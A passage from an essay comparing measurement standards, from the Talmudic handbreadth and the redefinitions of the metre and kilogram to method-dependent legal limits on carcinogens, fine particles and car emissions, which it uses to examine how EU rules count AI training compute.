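The dispute produced two metric values in the twentieth century. Hebrew University's *Modern Scans May Show Traces of the Original Dimensions of the Tefach* (2020) gives them as 8 centimetres for Rabbi Avraham Chaim Naeh and 9.6 for Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, known as the Chazon Ish. Amar lists their eggs at 57 and 100 cubic centimetres. Dividing each volume by 7.2, the number of cubic thumbs in an egg under the Talmudic conversion, and taking the cube root gives thumbs of 1.99 and 2.40 centimetres. At four thumbs each, the handbreadths are 8.0 and 9.6 centimetres. Both men's figures therefore fit the same conversion, and they disagreed about the sizes of the egg and the thumb.

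A sukkah's roof may be at most 20 cubits high, which is 9.6 metres by Naeh's measure and 11.52 metres by the Chazon Ish's, so a roof at 10.5 metres is lawful only by the Chazon Ish's. His larger measures are stricter only for minimums, such as a sukkah's least height of ten handbreadths, which is 96 centimetres by his measure and 80 by Naeh's. People often think of his measures as the strict ones in general because they require more matzah.

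The gap is wider for volumes. Three cubic cubits, the legal minimum for a ritual bath, come to 332 litres by Naeh's handbreadth and 573 by the Chazon Ish's. Ajdler, who favours 524 litres, mentions a bath at Masada with a working volume of about 420 litres. Its builders made it shortly before the Romans destroyed the Temple in 70 CE, and he thinks they kept the purity laws strictly. The bath meets Naeh's minimum but not the Chazon Ish's or Ajdler's. Ajdler suggests that its builders may have followed a minority opinion. One bath can't settle the matter, but it is direct evidence, because its builders had to meet a legal minimum.

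### The storage jars

*The Morphology of Iron Age Storage Jars* (Karasik, Harush and Smilansky, 2020) used three-dimensional scans of 307 jars to compare three groups made in the kingdoms of Judah and Israel between the tenth and seventh centuries BCE. The jars' height, volume and shape varied a great deal, even among jars from one place and period, but the average inner diameter of the rim stayed between 8.85 and 8.97 centimetres.

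The researchers compared the rims with the US Army's hand measurements and found them close to the men's average of 8.67 centimetres. They concluded that the potters had probably used the handbreadth as a standard. The university's announcement noted that the result falls between the values of Naeh and the Chazon Ish. If a rim of 8.9 centimetres were the legal unit, the 20-cubit limit would be 10.7 metres.

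The jars' rims are weak evidence of a legal unit, though. A potter could have measured with his own hand without knowing of any official handbreadth, and the opening had to be wide enough for a hand to clean the jar. The researchers also suggest a possible legal motive, because a later rule held that impurity does not pass through an opening smaller than a handbreadth each way. But Harush was cautious about this in Borschel-Dan's *Rabbinic debate settled?* in The Times of Israel, where she says of the potters, "Maybe they have rules, but I don't know."

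In the same article, the team also scanned 259 jars that potters made in the first century CE, from Shuafat, near Jerusalem. Their rims averaged 7.87 ± 0.79 centimetres, close to the 7.82 of female soldiers, and the team inferred that the potters were mostly women. These jars are far closer in time to the Mishnah than the Iron Age ones, and their rims are close to Naeh's 8 centimetres. Using their average as the handbreadth would put the limit at 9.4 metres. The limit therefore depends on which jars one chooses and on whether the legal handbreadth was that of a man's hand.

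Rabbi Michael Abraham raises a more basic objection in *On Armchair Research and "Computational Archaeology"*. He points out that the researchers assumed hands had not changed in three thousand years. If so, modern hands already give the size of the ancient handbreadth, and the jars add nothing. He had read only press reports, and he acknowledged that the paper might answer him. His objection holds against using the jars to find the unit, but they may still help with Landau's puzzle. If thumbs and hands had both grown by a quarter, men's hands would once have averaged about 6.9 centimetres. Potters with such hands would be unlikely to produce rims of 8.9 centimetres, provided that they measured by hand.

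### Why a community keeps its measure

New evidence has changed practice very little. The blog Life in Israel (2019) reported that Amar himself would not change how much matzah he eats, because his Yemenite community had always assumed that ancient eggs were like modern ones. Naeh, too, was defending the smaller measure that people in Jerusalem already used.

The Chazon Ish gave the fullest reason for not reopening the question. According to dafyomi.co.il's summary, he held that God authorised the sages to fix the measures, and that people then estimate by what the sages chose. Earlier generations who used eggs had made no mistake, since they knew of no discrepancy. Once Landau and others had found the discrepancy, the authorities settled on thumbs, and their decision stands even if thumbs change size in future. This view gives little reason to revise the law when an archaeologist finds an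 egg, and Amar notes that the Chazon Ish opposed relying on such finds.

Other rabbis appealed to continuity. Peninei Halakha's *Calculating the Size of a Kezayit for Torah Commandments* explains that Sephardic Jews disregard Landau's doubled measure because communities near the land of Israel handed down their own without a break. *Mishneh Halachos* calls it a disgrace to the early sages to suppose that they had never eaten enough matzah. Keeping the inherited measure is also practical, because neighbours, builders and judges need to use the same number, and the evidence about the original size keeps changing. A community that followed the evidence would have moved its height limit to 10.7 metres based on the Iron Age jars, or to 9.4 based on the Roman ones.

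Keeping the old value does little harm when an error makes people do more than they must. If ancient eggs were about 42 cubic centimetres, someone who follows Naeh's figure of 57 only eats some extra matzah. With a maximum, though, an error can allow people to exceed the limit. Under the Talmudic conversion, an egg of 42 cubic centimetres gives a handbreadth of 7.2 centimetres and a height limit of 8.64 metres. The roof at 9.2 metres, which Naeh and the Chazon Ish both allow, would then be too high.

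For Passover night, Peninei Halakha advises keeping the customary measure as the rule and using Landau's as a margin. By the customary measure, a third of a machine-made matzah is enough. Ideally, people should eat two thirds, which also satisfies Landau's measure. Those who follow the custom of eating two olives' bulk would eat that much anyway. Anyone who finds two thirds difficult may eat one third and still say the blessing.

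## Units tied to an object, a procedure or a constant of nature

The metre and the kilogram also began as inherited measures defined by particular objects. Since 1889, metrologists, the scientists who maintain units, have replaced the definition of the metre twice and that of the kilogram once. Each time they kept the unit's size and changed what defined it.

### From a bar to the speed of light

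At the end of the eighteenth century, the founders of the metric system wanted a unit of length that anyone could find in nature. *Historical notes on the development of the International System of Units* (2019), by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), mentions one candidate, the length of a pendulum that beats seconds. That length varies with location because gravity is stronger near the poles, so the pendulum has to be about 5 millimetres longer at the pole than at the equator. For practical reasons the French used objects instead, and in 1799 they deposited a platinum metre and a platinum kilogram in the national archives.

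An international conference approved a new metal bar in 1889, and the metre became the distance between two lines engraved on it. *SI units*, a page by Britain's national measurement laboratory, NPL, points out that the definition of such a unit is also its realisation, the physical way of producing it. If the bar grew slightly, the metre would grow with it and everything else would measure slightly less, but nobody could show that the bar was too long. *On the Measurability*, by Maguire and Maguire, describes the philosopher Pollock's view that no one can measure the prototype metre within the metric system, because measuring in metres consists of comparing things with it.

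In 1960 the conference redefined the metre by the wavelength of a particular light from krypton-86 atoms. Any laboratory with the right lamp could now produce a metre by counting wavelengths, and krypton atoms do not wear down. A faulty lamp or a miscount would give that laboratory a wrong metre without changing the unit itself. But no laboratory could produce a metre more accurately than that light allowed.

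Since 1983 the metre has been the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. This makes the speed of light exactly 299,792,458 metres per second, so any measurement that gives another number is in error. The metre now depends on the second, which used to be 1/86,400 of an average solar day. The Earth turns too irregularly for that, and in 1967 the conference tied the second to a frequency of the caesium atom. BIPM notes that clocks based on other atoms are now more reproducible than caesium clocks by some orders of magnitude, so the second has the same weakness that the krypton metre had.

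### The kilogram and its copies

The kilogram began with a procedure. According to Physics World's *The international system of units*, the French government defined the gram in 1795 as the weight of a one-centimetre cube of water at 4 °C. Anyone could follow this procedure, but the result depended on the purity of the water and how well the person measured the cube and the temperature. A gram is also too small to be much use to a shopkeeper, so the government ordered a metal standard a thousand times heavier. The conference of 1889 replaced it with a platinum-iridium cylinder, whose mass became the kilogram by definition. The makers produced forty similar cylinders, and most went to the member states as national copies.

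According to BIPM's history, weighings in 1946 showed the copies diverging from the prototype on average, and those of 1989 to 1991 put the median difference at about 25 micrograms for the original set. The usual account gives a higher figure, a gain of about 50 micrograms in a century. Even 50 micrograms is only one part in 20 million of a kilogram. The same proportional error in a sukkah's height limit of 9.6 metres would be about half a thousandth of a millimetre.

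Nobody could say which cylinders had changed, because a balance only compares one object with another, just as Landau's box only compared thumbs with eggs. Officially the copies had gained mass, since the prototype was one kilogram by definition. The prototype's disagreement with many copies didn't prove that the prototype had changed, because the copies were all made of the same alloy and a single cause could have made them all heavier. EurekAlert!'s *the International Prototype of the Kilogram*, a caption to a photograph of the cylinder, says that "no one really knows why".

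The definition also needed a rule about dirt. The cylinders collect up to about a microgram of contamination from the air each year, so the kilogram was officially the mass of the prototype just after a prescribed cleaning. When BIPM staff washed it in 2014, for the first time in 22 years, it lost 17 micrograms. Including the dirt would therefore have changed the kilogram by nearly as much as the divergence that had caused concern.

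The 2014 weighings also showed that the prototype's six official copies had changed by only one microgram on average since 1991, relative to the prototype, so the divergence had apparently stopped. But the BIPM had kept the prototype in a safe all that time, because it was too precious to use, and had relied on other cylinders for everyday calibrations. Those cylinders had drifted more, losing enough mass that the BIPM had been assigning masses that were 35 micrograms too high. It had estimated the uncertainty from this source at 7 micrograms.

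### The definition of 2019 and the document beside it

The present definition of the kilogram took effect on 20 May 2019. It sets the Planck constant, a fixed quantity in quantum physics, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. One joule-second is one kilogram times one square metre per second. The metre and the second already had definitions, so fixing this number leaves only one possible size for the kilogram.

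BIPM keeps the instructions for weighing an object separate from the definition, in its *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021). The bureau revises this online document as methods improve, and it currently describes two main ones.

A Kibble balance is one way to measure mass using the definition of the kilogram, which fixes the value of the Planck constant. A current *I* runs through a coil in a magnetic field, and the force on the coil holds up an object of mass *m*. If the field has strength *B*, the wire has length *l* and the acceleration due to gravity is *g*, then *mg = IBl*. The field and the wire are hard to measure accurately, so the operators also move the coil through the same field at speed *v* and measure the voltage this produces, *U = vBl*. Combining the two equations removes *B* and *l* and gives *m = IU/(gv)*. Laboratories can measure current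 and voltage through quantum effects that depend on the Planck constant, which ties the measured mass to the definition.

The other method is to count atoms. Technicians make a nearly perfect sphere of about one kilogram from a silicon crystal that is almost entirely the isotope silicon-28. The atoms sit in a repeating pattern of small cubes, with eight atoms to a cube. Researchers divide the volume of the sphere by the volume of one cube and multiply by eight to get the number of atoms. They multiply that number by the mass of one atom, which physicists know very accurately in terms of the Planck constant, to get the mass of the sphere.

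The definition doesn't mention either method, so a laboratory can adopt a better one without changing the kilogram. A realisation can also be wrong now, which was impossible for the prototype because its mass defined the kilogram.

Metrologists checked that the two methods agreed before relying on them. The conference accepted the principle of the new definition in 2011, when the experimental results did not yet fully agree. The committee in charge asked for at least three independent experiments, covering both methods, with consistent results and uncertainties of no more than five parts in a hundred million. The conference adopted the definition in 2018, once the results were consistent. The definition used a value of the constant that left the old prototype at one kilogram, give or take 10 micrograms, so the values on existing calibration certificates stayed the same and only their uncertainties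 grew slightly.

Laboratories still have to check their realisations of the kilogram against each other. Stock, Ziane and colleagues (2026) report the third such comparison under the new definition. According to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March 2026*, ten institutes took part, six with Kibble balances, one with a related device called a joule balance and three with silicon spheres. Their results do not yet agree as closely as metrologists want, so official calibrations use a consensus value drawn from the last three comparisons. Since March 2026, mass values based on the old prototype have needed a correction of minus 12 micrograms, compared with minus 7 before. The kilogram in practical use therefore moved by 5 micrograms while its definition stayed the same. Unlike the drift of the working cylinders, this change has a date and a published size,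 so anyone can correct an old certificate for it.

Calibrations are less precise under the new system. BIPM's *Mass Metrology Projects* (2022) gives a typical calibration uncertainty of 5 micrograms relative to the old prototype and 21 micrograms relative to the consensus value. But the smaller figure includes only the bureau's uncertainty in comparing an object with the prototype, not any change in the prototype itself.

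### Does a new method measure the same thing?

Physicists regard the metre of 1983 as a more accurate version of the metre of 1889. Percy Bridgman, the American physicist behind operational definitions, gave a reason to doubt this. He worked with pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before. Every existing gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to keep inventing new ones. This made him wary of assuming that a word like "pressure" still meant the same thing where the old instruments no longer worked.

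Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, took length as his main example. A person measures a house by laying a rod along it repeatedly and counting how many times it fits. A surveyor measures a large piece of land using angles between beams of light, assuming that light travels in straight lines. Bridgman argued that a concept is "synonymous with a corresponding set of operations", so length by rod and length by light are two concepts and should strictly have two names. People use one name because the two methods have given the same numbers wherever anyone could try both. He warned that more accurate measurements might show the two methods giving different numbers.

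On a strict reading, this makes scientific improvement hard to understand. If length is whatever the rod gives, the rod can't be inaccurate, and someone who switches to light is measuring a different quantity. Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) cites Donald Gillies's point that a method that fully defines its own quantity is automatically valid, so there is no point in testing it. Carl Hempel argued that science would end up with an endless number of separate lengths and temperatures. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his statement went too far when taken out of context.

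In his own reply, Chang keeps Bridgman's caution but drops the claim that measuring is all there is to a concept. His example is Josiah Wedgwood, the eighteenth-century potter, whose kilns were too hot for mercury thermometers. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks in great heat and based a temperature scale on the shrinkage. He later converted it to Fahrenheit, which put red heat at 1,077 degrees and one of his furnaces at 21,877. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that the scale put the melting point of silver at about four and a half times the figure for red heat, although anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that they melt soon after they glow bright red. Even without a better thermometer, Daniell could tell that Wedgwood's numbers were wrong, because he knew how long silver takes to melt and how much fuel it takes.

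Chang also describes improvement as a series of corrections. People began with rough feelings of hot and cold, built instruments that mostly agreed with them, and then trusted the instruments over the feelings where the two conflicted. Tal (2013) describes a later step in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*. Nineteenth-century scientists chose the expansion of air as their temperature standard after testing how reproducible the results were with different fluids.

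Eran Tal's answer starts from the difference between an instrument's reading and a measurement result. A steel rod might fit along a wall exactly four times, but the surveyor has to infer the wall's length from that reading, using a theory of how the rod's own length changes with temperature. A better theory gives a more accurate result from the same rod. *Making Time* (2016) describes standard-setting as a kind of legislation, in which scientists adjust the theory and the physical standards in turn until the two fit. They can judge accuracy by whether independent methods agree within their stated uncertainties, as the laboratories do with the kilogram. The methods might share an error, but this is less likely for a Kibble balance and a silicon sphere, which rely on different physics, than for forty cylinders of one alloy.

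Both replies need evidence from outside the method. Daniell had his experience with crucibles, and the mass laboratories have each other's results. A method-defined quantity has no such evidence, because it exists only relative to a prescribed test, and another test measures something else. Wedgwood's scale was close to being a method-defined quantity at first. As long as he used it only to record how much his own clay had shrunk, it could not be wrong, and a potter with different clay would have had a different scale.

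Vague definitions cause a related problem. Tal's *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "definitional uncertainty" for the part of a measurement's uncertainty that comes from vagueness about what is being measured. Better instruments can't reduce it. If the old definition of the kilogram had not mentioned cleaning, two laboratories with perfect instruments could have weighed the prototype in 2014, one before it was cleaned and one after, and disagreed by 17 micrograms without either making a mistake.

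### Counting operations

Training compute is safer than mass or length in one respect, because it is a count. Tal's entry explains that the psychologist S. S. Stevens placed counts of separate objects on what he called an "absolute" scale. The number for a length changes when metres are converted to inches, but a dozen eggs is twelve in any system. A compute threshold therefore doesn't depend on any bar or cylinder that might change.

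People can only count things if they agree on what one of them is. A one-kilogram sphere of silicon-28 contains about 2.15 × 10^25 atoms, roughly twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Laboratories can determine the number of atoms to within a few parts in a hundred million, whereas the European Commission accepts an error of 30% for operations. The laboratories have an advantage because atoms are separate objects in nature, so two physicists working independently will count the same ones. When a chip carries out a multiplication and an addition as one instruction, people have to decide whether that is one operation or two, because no experiment could settle it.

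No single factor converts between counting a combined instruction as one operation and counting it as two, because the ratio depends on the mix of instructions in the training run. A run with 4 × 10^24 combined instructions and 10^24 separate additions totals 5 × 10^24 operations under the first method and 9 × 10^24 under the second, which is 1.8 times as many. For a run with only combined instructions, the ratio is exactly two.

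The second convention is about which operations count toward the total. Metrologists had to decide whether dirt on the prototype counted as part of the kilogram, but the choice changed the result by only 17 parts in a billion. In the DeepSeek case, including later training could raise the total by a quarter.

Even so, compute is only partly method-defined. Once a rule specifies what counts as one operation and which operations to include, the total is a fact about what the chips did, and a developer can get it wrong. Until then, the total has definitional uncertainty, which better record-keeping can't remove. If two of the estimation methods open to developers follow different conventions, a regulator should take Bridgman's strict view, because the methods measure two quantities under one name.

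Regulators could copy the comparisons between laboratories fairly easily. They could give several teams the records of the same training run and ask each to calculate the total compute and estimate the error. Totals that differed by much more than the estimated errors would suggest that the rules leave something unspecified.

The separation between a definition and its instructions is harder to copy. The EU has a formally similar arrangement, with the threshold in the AI Act and much of the counting procedure in guidelines that the Commission can revise. But any method the BIPM adds to its document has to produce the same kilogram as the others, because they all depend on the same constant. No constant ties a new way of counting operations to the old one, so if the Commission changes which operations to count, some developers may gain or lose duties even though the Act has not changed.

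Metrologists avoid this kind of break by choosing numbers that keep the unit's size, but a legislature that changes which training it counts may be unable to adjust its threshold to keep covering the same developers. Suppose a law counts only pretraining and sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. One developer uses 1.05 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and adds 1% in later training. Another uses 9.5 × 10^24 in pretraining, and later training makes up a fifth of its total. The law covers only the first. If the legislature then includes later training, the totals become 1.06 × 10^25 and 1.19 × 10^25, so any threshold low enough to cover the first developer will also cover the second.

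## Legal limits that depended on the test

A legislature can settle which method to use by writing one test into the law, so that the limit applies to a method-defined quantity. American food law prescribed no test for cancer-causing additives in 1958, and advances in chemistry made the rule stricter while its wording stayed the same. American air law specifies its test in detail, including the thickness of a filter. European car law also prescribed a test, but later had to replace it while keeping the target equally demanding.

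### A limit of zero

The Delaney Clause, part of a 1958 law that required food additives to be safe, prevents any additive from being considered safe if it is "found to induce cancer" in people or animals (U.S. Code, *Food additives*, 2013). The clause contains no number, so the permitted amount of such an additive is zero.

*Les v. Reilly* (1992), a ruling on the clause by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the clause's origin. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed small quantities of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Delaney wanted the door to such permissions "slammed shut and locked". Scientists had told Congress that they could not determine a safe level for any carcinogen, which made a complete ban look like the only safe choice.

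But no laboratory can measure zero. A chemist who finds nothing knows only that the amount is below what the method can detect. That limit was often in the parts per million in the 1950s and in the parts per billion by the 1980s. A food with 50 parts per billion of a carcinogen could have tested clean in the 1950s and contaminated three decades later. This tool drift makes the rule steadily stricter, because detection methods improve over time.

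Better detection also brought more substances under the clause. An additive is anything reasonably expected to become a component of food, including chemicals that seep out of packaging. The legal scholar Merrill expected the clause to cause the most disruption through its growing application to packaging. Animal testing also widened the clause's reach, since a substance became illegal only once somebody found that it caused cancer.

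Congress dealt with part of the problem in 1962 by making an exception for substances in animal feed. Farmers were giving cattle a synthetic hormone, DES, that caused cancer. Under the exception, a farmer may use such a substance if it doesn't harm the animals and "no residue" is found in the meat, milk or eggs by methods that the government prescribes or approves. A more sensitive instrument therefore has no legal effect until officials approve it. The statute also exempts their choice of method from its usual procedures for objections and court review.

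Officials still had to decide how sensitive an approved method should be. The FDA's 1987 rules require a method that can detect the concentration that would give a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. Suppose a tenth of the test animals develop tumours when their diet contains 100 parts per million of a drug. If risk falls in proportion to dose, a risk of one in a million corresponds to one part per billion. The required sensitivity then depends on the estimated danger and no longer on the best instrument available. But the risk level is a policy choice. In 1973 the FDA had proposed one in 100 million, which in this example would have required a method a hundred times more sensitive.

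The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted something similar for pesticides, but the statute gave it no such exception. The National Academies' *Regulating Pesticides in Food* explains that, for raw crops, the law let the agency weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks and set a permitted level. The same residue counted as a food additive if processing concentrated it above that level. Suppose the level for grapes was 10 parts per million. Raisins with 9 parts per million needed no further approval, but raisins with 12 did, and the Delaney Clause prohibited that approval if the pesticide caused cancer.

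In October 1988 the EPA listed a number of pesticides as carcinogens and announced that it would still allow those whose risk was "de minimis" (negligible). It kept its approvals for four of them, including benomyl on raisins. It defended this partly with the National Academies' finding that whether a pesticide became concentrated during processing might have little to do with its risk of causing cancer. A strict reading of the law could ban one pesticide and permit a more dangerous one that did not concentrate.

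The Ninth Circuit rejected the policy in July 1992. Its judges noted that the EPA was not alone in criticising the clause, but they found the wording clear and wrote, "If there is to be a change, it is for Congress to direct." Another appeal court had already refused a negligible-risk exception for food colours. The Ninth Circuit's ruling also threatened pesticide approvals for raw crops. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, a separate EPA policy meant that a pesticide that could not get approval for processed food also lost its approval for raw food.

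Congress had known of the difficulty for years. GAO (1981) had reviewed the clause at the request of seven members and set out several alternatives. In 1996 the Food Quality Protection Act took pesticide residues out of the definition of a food additive. Raw and processed food now have the same standard, a reasonable certainty of no harm, and the EPA sets a permitted level for each pesticide. The clause still applies to other additives. *Food Additive Reform*, an article from the food-law institute FDLI, describes how the FDA later banned several artificial flavourings that it had itself assessed as harmless, because they had caused cancer in rodents at extremely high doses.

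The four pesticides in *Les v. Reilly* had become illegal because of new animal tests, not better chemical detection, so prescribing a chemical method would not have kept them legal. Congress had to replace the zero limit with a level that officials could set according to risk.

### Air that has to pass through a particular filter

PM2.5 is fine particles in the air, up to about 2.5 micrometres across, that can reach deep into the lungs. In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* reports that a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the change in June 2026.

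*40 CFR Part 50, Appendix L* (2016), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the reference method. A pump draws in one cubic metre of air an hour for 23 to 25 hours. The air enters through an inlet that manufacturers must build to published drawings, passes through a device that removes larger particles, and leaves the fine ones on a Teflon filter 46.2 millimetres wide. Technicians weigh the filter before and after sampling. Before each weighing, they keep it for at least 24 hours at 20 to 23 °C and, in most cases, 30 to 40% humidity. The concentration is the gain in weight divided by the volume of air.

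These details affect the result because some particles evaporate from a warm filter and others absorb water from damp air. A cooler sampler or a more humid weighing room would therefore give a higher figure. At the annual limit, a day's air leaves 216 micrograms of particles on the filter. When the humidity rises from 35 to 40%, the filter itself may gain up to 10 micrograms, nearly 5% of that amount.

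No one can say which temperature and humidity give the particles' true mass. The regulation describes accuracy as difficult to define "in an absolute sense", and defines it as agreement with a reference sampler running alongside. The limit of 9 therefore depends on the method, since a different sampler could collect a different mass from the same air, which would make the same limit stricter or more lenient.

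The supply of parts can become a legal matter. EPA's *List of Designated Reference and Equivalent Methods* (2026) includes an approved change to several of one company's samplers, made because the flow meter's maker was discontinuing it.

The reference method is slow, since a technician has to collect and weigh a filter for every daily figure. Regulators therefore also accept other instruments, under rules in the eCFR's *Ambient Air Monitoring Reference and Equivalent Methods* (2026). To win approval for a monitor that reports every hour, a manufacturer runs three of them beside three reference samplers at four sites:

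- the Los Angeles basin or California's Central Valley, in both summer and winter
- a western city with cold weather, wind and dust, in winter
- a midwestern city with high nitrates, in winter
- a humid northeastern or mid-Atlantic city with high sulphates, in summer

Each of these five campaigns must produce at least 23 valid daily comparisons. For each site, the manufacturer plots the monitor's readings against the reference readings and fits a straight line. The line's slope must be between 0.90 and 1.10. Limits also apply to its intercept, the constant amount the monitor adds or subtracts, and to how closely the readings follow the line.

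These tolerances are wide for a limit of 9. With a slope of exactly 1, the rules allow an intercept of up to 1.85 micrograms, so an approved monitor could read 10.85 when the reference method gives 9, an error of 21%. At the old limit of 12, the same intercept would have caused an error of 15%. When the EPA tightened the limit, a permitted error in the instrument became more likely to decide whether an area complied.

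The Teledyne T640 is a monitor that estimates the mass of particles from the light they scatter. According to EPA (2024), the agency approved it in 2016, and the number in use grew from about 30 in 2017 to about 400 in 2023. State agencies reported early on that its readings were about 20% higher than those of reference samplers beside it, and that the gap was larger in wildfire smoke. With a 20% error, an area with 8 micrograms by the reference method would measure 9.6 on the T640 and exceed the limit.

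The T640's measured error depended on which reference samplers it was compared with. In an EPA presentation, *T640/T640x Validation Templates*, Hanley (2022) gave the monitor's bias as 20.9% against the states' own reference samplers but only 8.3% against the samplers that auditors brought to the sites. The agency's goal was to stay within 10%, so the monitor missed the goal in the first comparison and met it in the second. The states' samplers read 8% lower than the auditors', which shows that results from a prescribed method can still vary with who carries it out.

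The manufacturer developed a correction that varies with temperature and concentration. The EPA approved it in 2023 and then applied it to all hourly readings back to 2017, keeping the originals on file. Georgia's environmental regulator had suggested simply multiplying every reading by 0.82 (Georgia EPD, 2026). AAPCA (2026), an association of state and local air agencies, wrote in March that the corrected readings were still significantly too high and that agencies were discarding them and moving to other instruments. It warned that an area that would have passed on reference readings might fail on T640 readings.

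Areas classed as over the limit face planning duties and stricter permits, so the remaining error matters to whole regions. The NR3 Coalition (2026), an industry group that asked the EPA to correct the data, says officials in Klamath Falls, Oregon, had to accept biased readings that seemed to cancel out the community's efforts to cut pollution. Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026) reports that a court has ordered the agency to identify the areas over the new limit by 6 February 2027.

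The legal definition of PM2.5 covers particles "as measured by" a reference method or an approved equivalent, so for years two legally valid instruments side by side could disagree about whether the air met the limit. The reference method did not prevent this, but officials could compare other instruments with it to discover the error, estimate its size and correct old data. Developers who estimate training compute for the EU can choose among methods that nobody is required to compare in this way.

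### One target and two driving tests

Since 2009 EU law has limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The 2020 target was 95 grams per kilometre across all manufacturers, adjusted for the weight of the cars each one sold. The emissions figure came from a laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), in which a car on rollers followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes.

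Manufacturers knew the pattern in advance and could design cars for it. The rules also let them choose favourable conditions, such as starting with a fully charged battery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars on the road used less than 10% more fuel than their official figures in 2001 and about 40% more by 2015. Much of the official improvement in those years therefore occurred only in laboratory tests.

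In September 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is longer and faster and allows less choice in how the test is run. A car that emitted 100 grams on the old test might emit 120 on the new one, so keeping the target at 95 grams would have made it much stricter. Multiplying the target by 1.2 for everyone would have helped some manufacturers and hurt others, because the ratio between the tests differs from car to car.

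The EU therefore required two emissions figures for each car during the transition. Under a 2017 regulation, laboratories tested the car on the WLTP, and a computer model called CO2MPAS used the results to calculate what the car would have emitted on the NEDC. The manufacturer also declared an NEDC figure. Authorities accepted the declared figure unless the model's was more than 4% higher, in which case the car could need a physical test on the old cycle. They also selected some cars at random for that test, to check both the manufacturers and the model.

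Until the end of 2020, manufacturers had to meet their targets in NEDC figures. The law then used each manufacturer's two averages for 2020 to convert its target:

new target = WLTP average × (NEDC target ÷ NEDC average)

A manufacturer with a target of 95, an NEDC average of 100 and a WLTP average of 120 would get a new target of 114. It would be 5% over its target both before and after the conversion. The formula keeps each manufacturer's percentage gap from its target the same. Metrologists achieve this for everyone at once when they redefine a unit.

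It also preserves the advantage of manufacturers that designed their cars to do well on the old test. Suppose two manufacturers both average 120 grams on the new test, but one averages 96 on the old test and the other 104. If both had a target of 95 on the old test, the first gets a new target of about 119 and the second about 110. The first has to cut its emissions by about one gram and the second by about ten, although their cars emit the same amount on the new test.

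The formula gave manufacturers, who had until then wanted low emissions figures, a reason to declare high ones. A high WLTP figure in 2020 would raise their later targets but carried no penalty under this law, since only the NEDC figure counted that year. If the manufacturer with a true average of 120 declared 126, its new target would be 119.7 instead of 114. It could then go back to declaring 120 and be almost compliant without improving its cars. The test rules did not prevent this, because they required only that a car emit no more than its manufacturer declared.

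In 2018 the European Commission reported that declared WLTP figures were on average 4.5% higher than the measured ones, and in some cases 13% higher. It also found signs that manufacturers had started tests with an empty battery or switched off the function that stops the engine at red lights. Both practices raise the measured figure as well as the declared one.

The EU responded to each practice separately. In 2018, the Commission amended its rules to clarify the test conditions and collect the measured data. The 2019 car-emissions regulation uses measured figures instead of declared ones to set the baseline for the 2025 and 2030 targets. Measured figures alone would not have been enough, because a manufacturer could still have inflated them by testing with an empty battery.

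### What a prescribed test costs

A prescribed test gives a stable number that different laboratories can reproduce and people can plan around. But those subject to the limit can design for the test, and the number can stop tracking the harm even if every measurement is correct. How much they design for the test depends partly on who controls the thing tested. A factory owner can't easily prepare the air that reaches a state's monitor, whereas a carmaker designs the car and chooses which one to submit. AI developers are closer to the carmaker, since they design the training run and also calculate its total compute.

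Replacing the test narrows the gap between the measured figure and the actual harm, but it also creates new gaps. The Commission reported in 2024 that new petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more on the road than their WLTP figures. Plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery and an engine, emitted about three and a half times their WLTP figures, mainly because drivers charged them less often than the test assumes.

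The Commission had those road figures because new cars in the EU now record their own fuel consumption. The figures reflect the harm more directly than any laboratory result, but they depend on traffic, weather and how people drive. Two identical cars can therefore give very different figures, and a manufacturer can't know a car's road figures when designing it. The EU uses the road data to monitor the gap between road and laboratory results, but still judges compliance by the laboratory test.

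## Two ways to calculate training compute and why they disagree

EU law lets AI developers choose how to calculate their training compute, whereas it makes every carmaker use the same laboratory test. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two methods. The architecture-based approach calculates the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, while the hardware-based approach uses the number of chips and how long they ran. Both should give the same total for the same run. When they don't, the cause may be a difference in conventions rather than a bad measurement.

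### Counting from the model's design

For large language models in which every parameter works on every token, the annex gives the rule of thumb as a formula:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data.

The six operations are easiest to see in a single layer, which turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers and has one parameter for each input-output pair. In the forward pass, the computer performs two operations for each parameter. It multiplies the input by the parameter, then adds the product to a running total for the output.

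In the backward pass, the computer multiplies the error at each output by the parameter and adds the product to a running total for the input, so that the previous layer can be corrected too. It also multiplies the error by the input to find how the parameter should change, and adds that product to a running total over many tokens. These two multiplications and two additions make four more operations. Developers sometimes freeze part of a model while they train the rest. Erben and colleagues count only four operations in total for a frozen parameter, because the computer doesn't need to work out how to change it.

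Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 operations, 4% below the EU's threshold.

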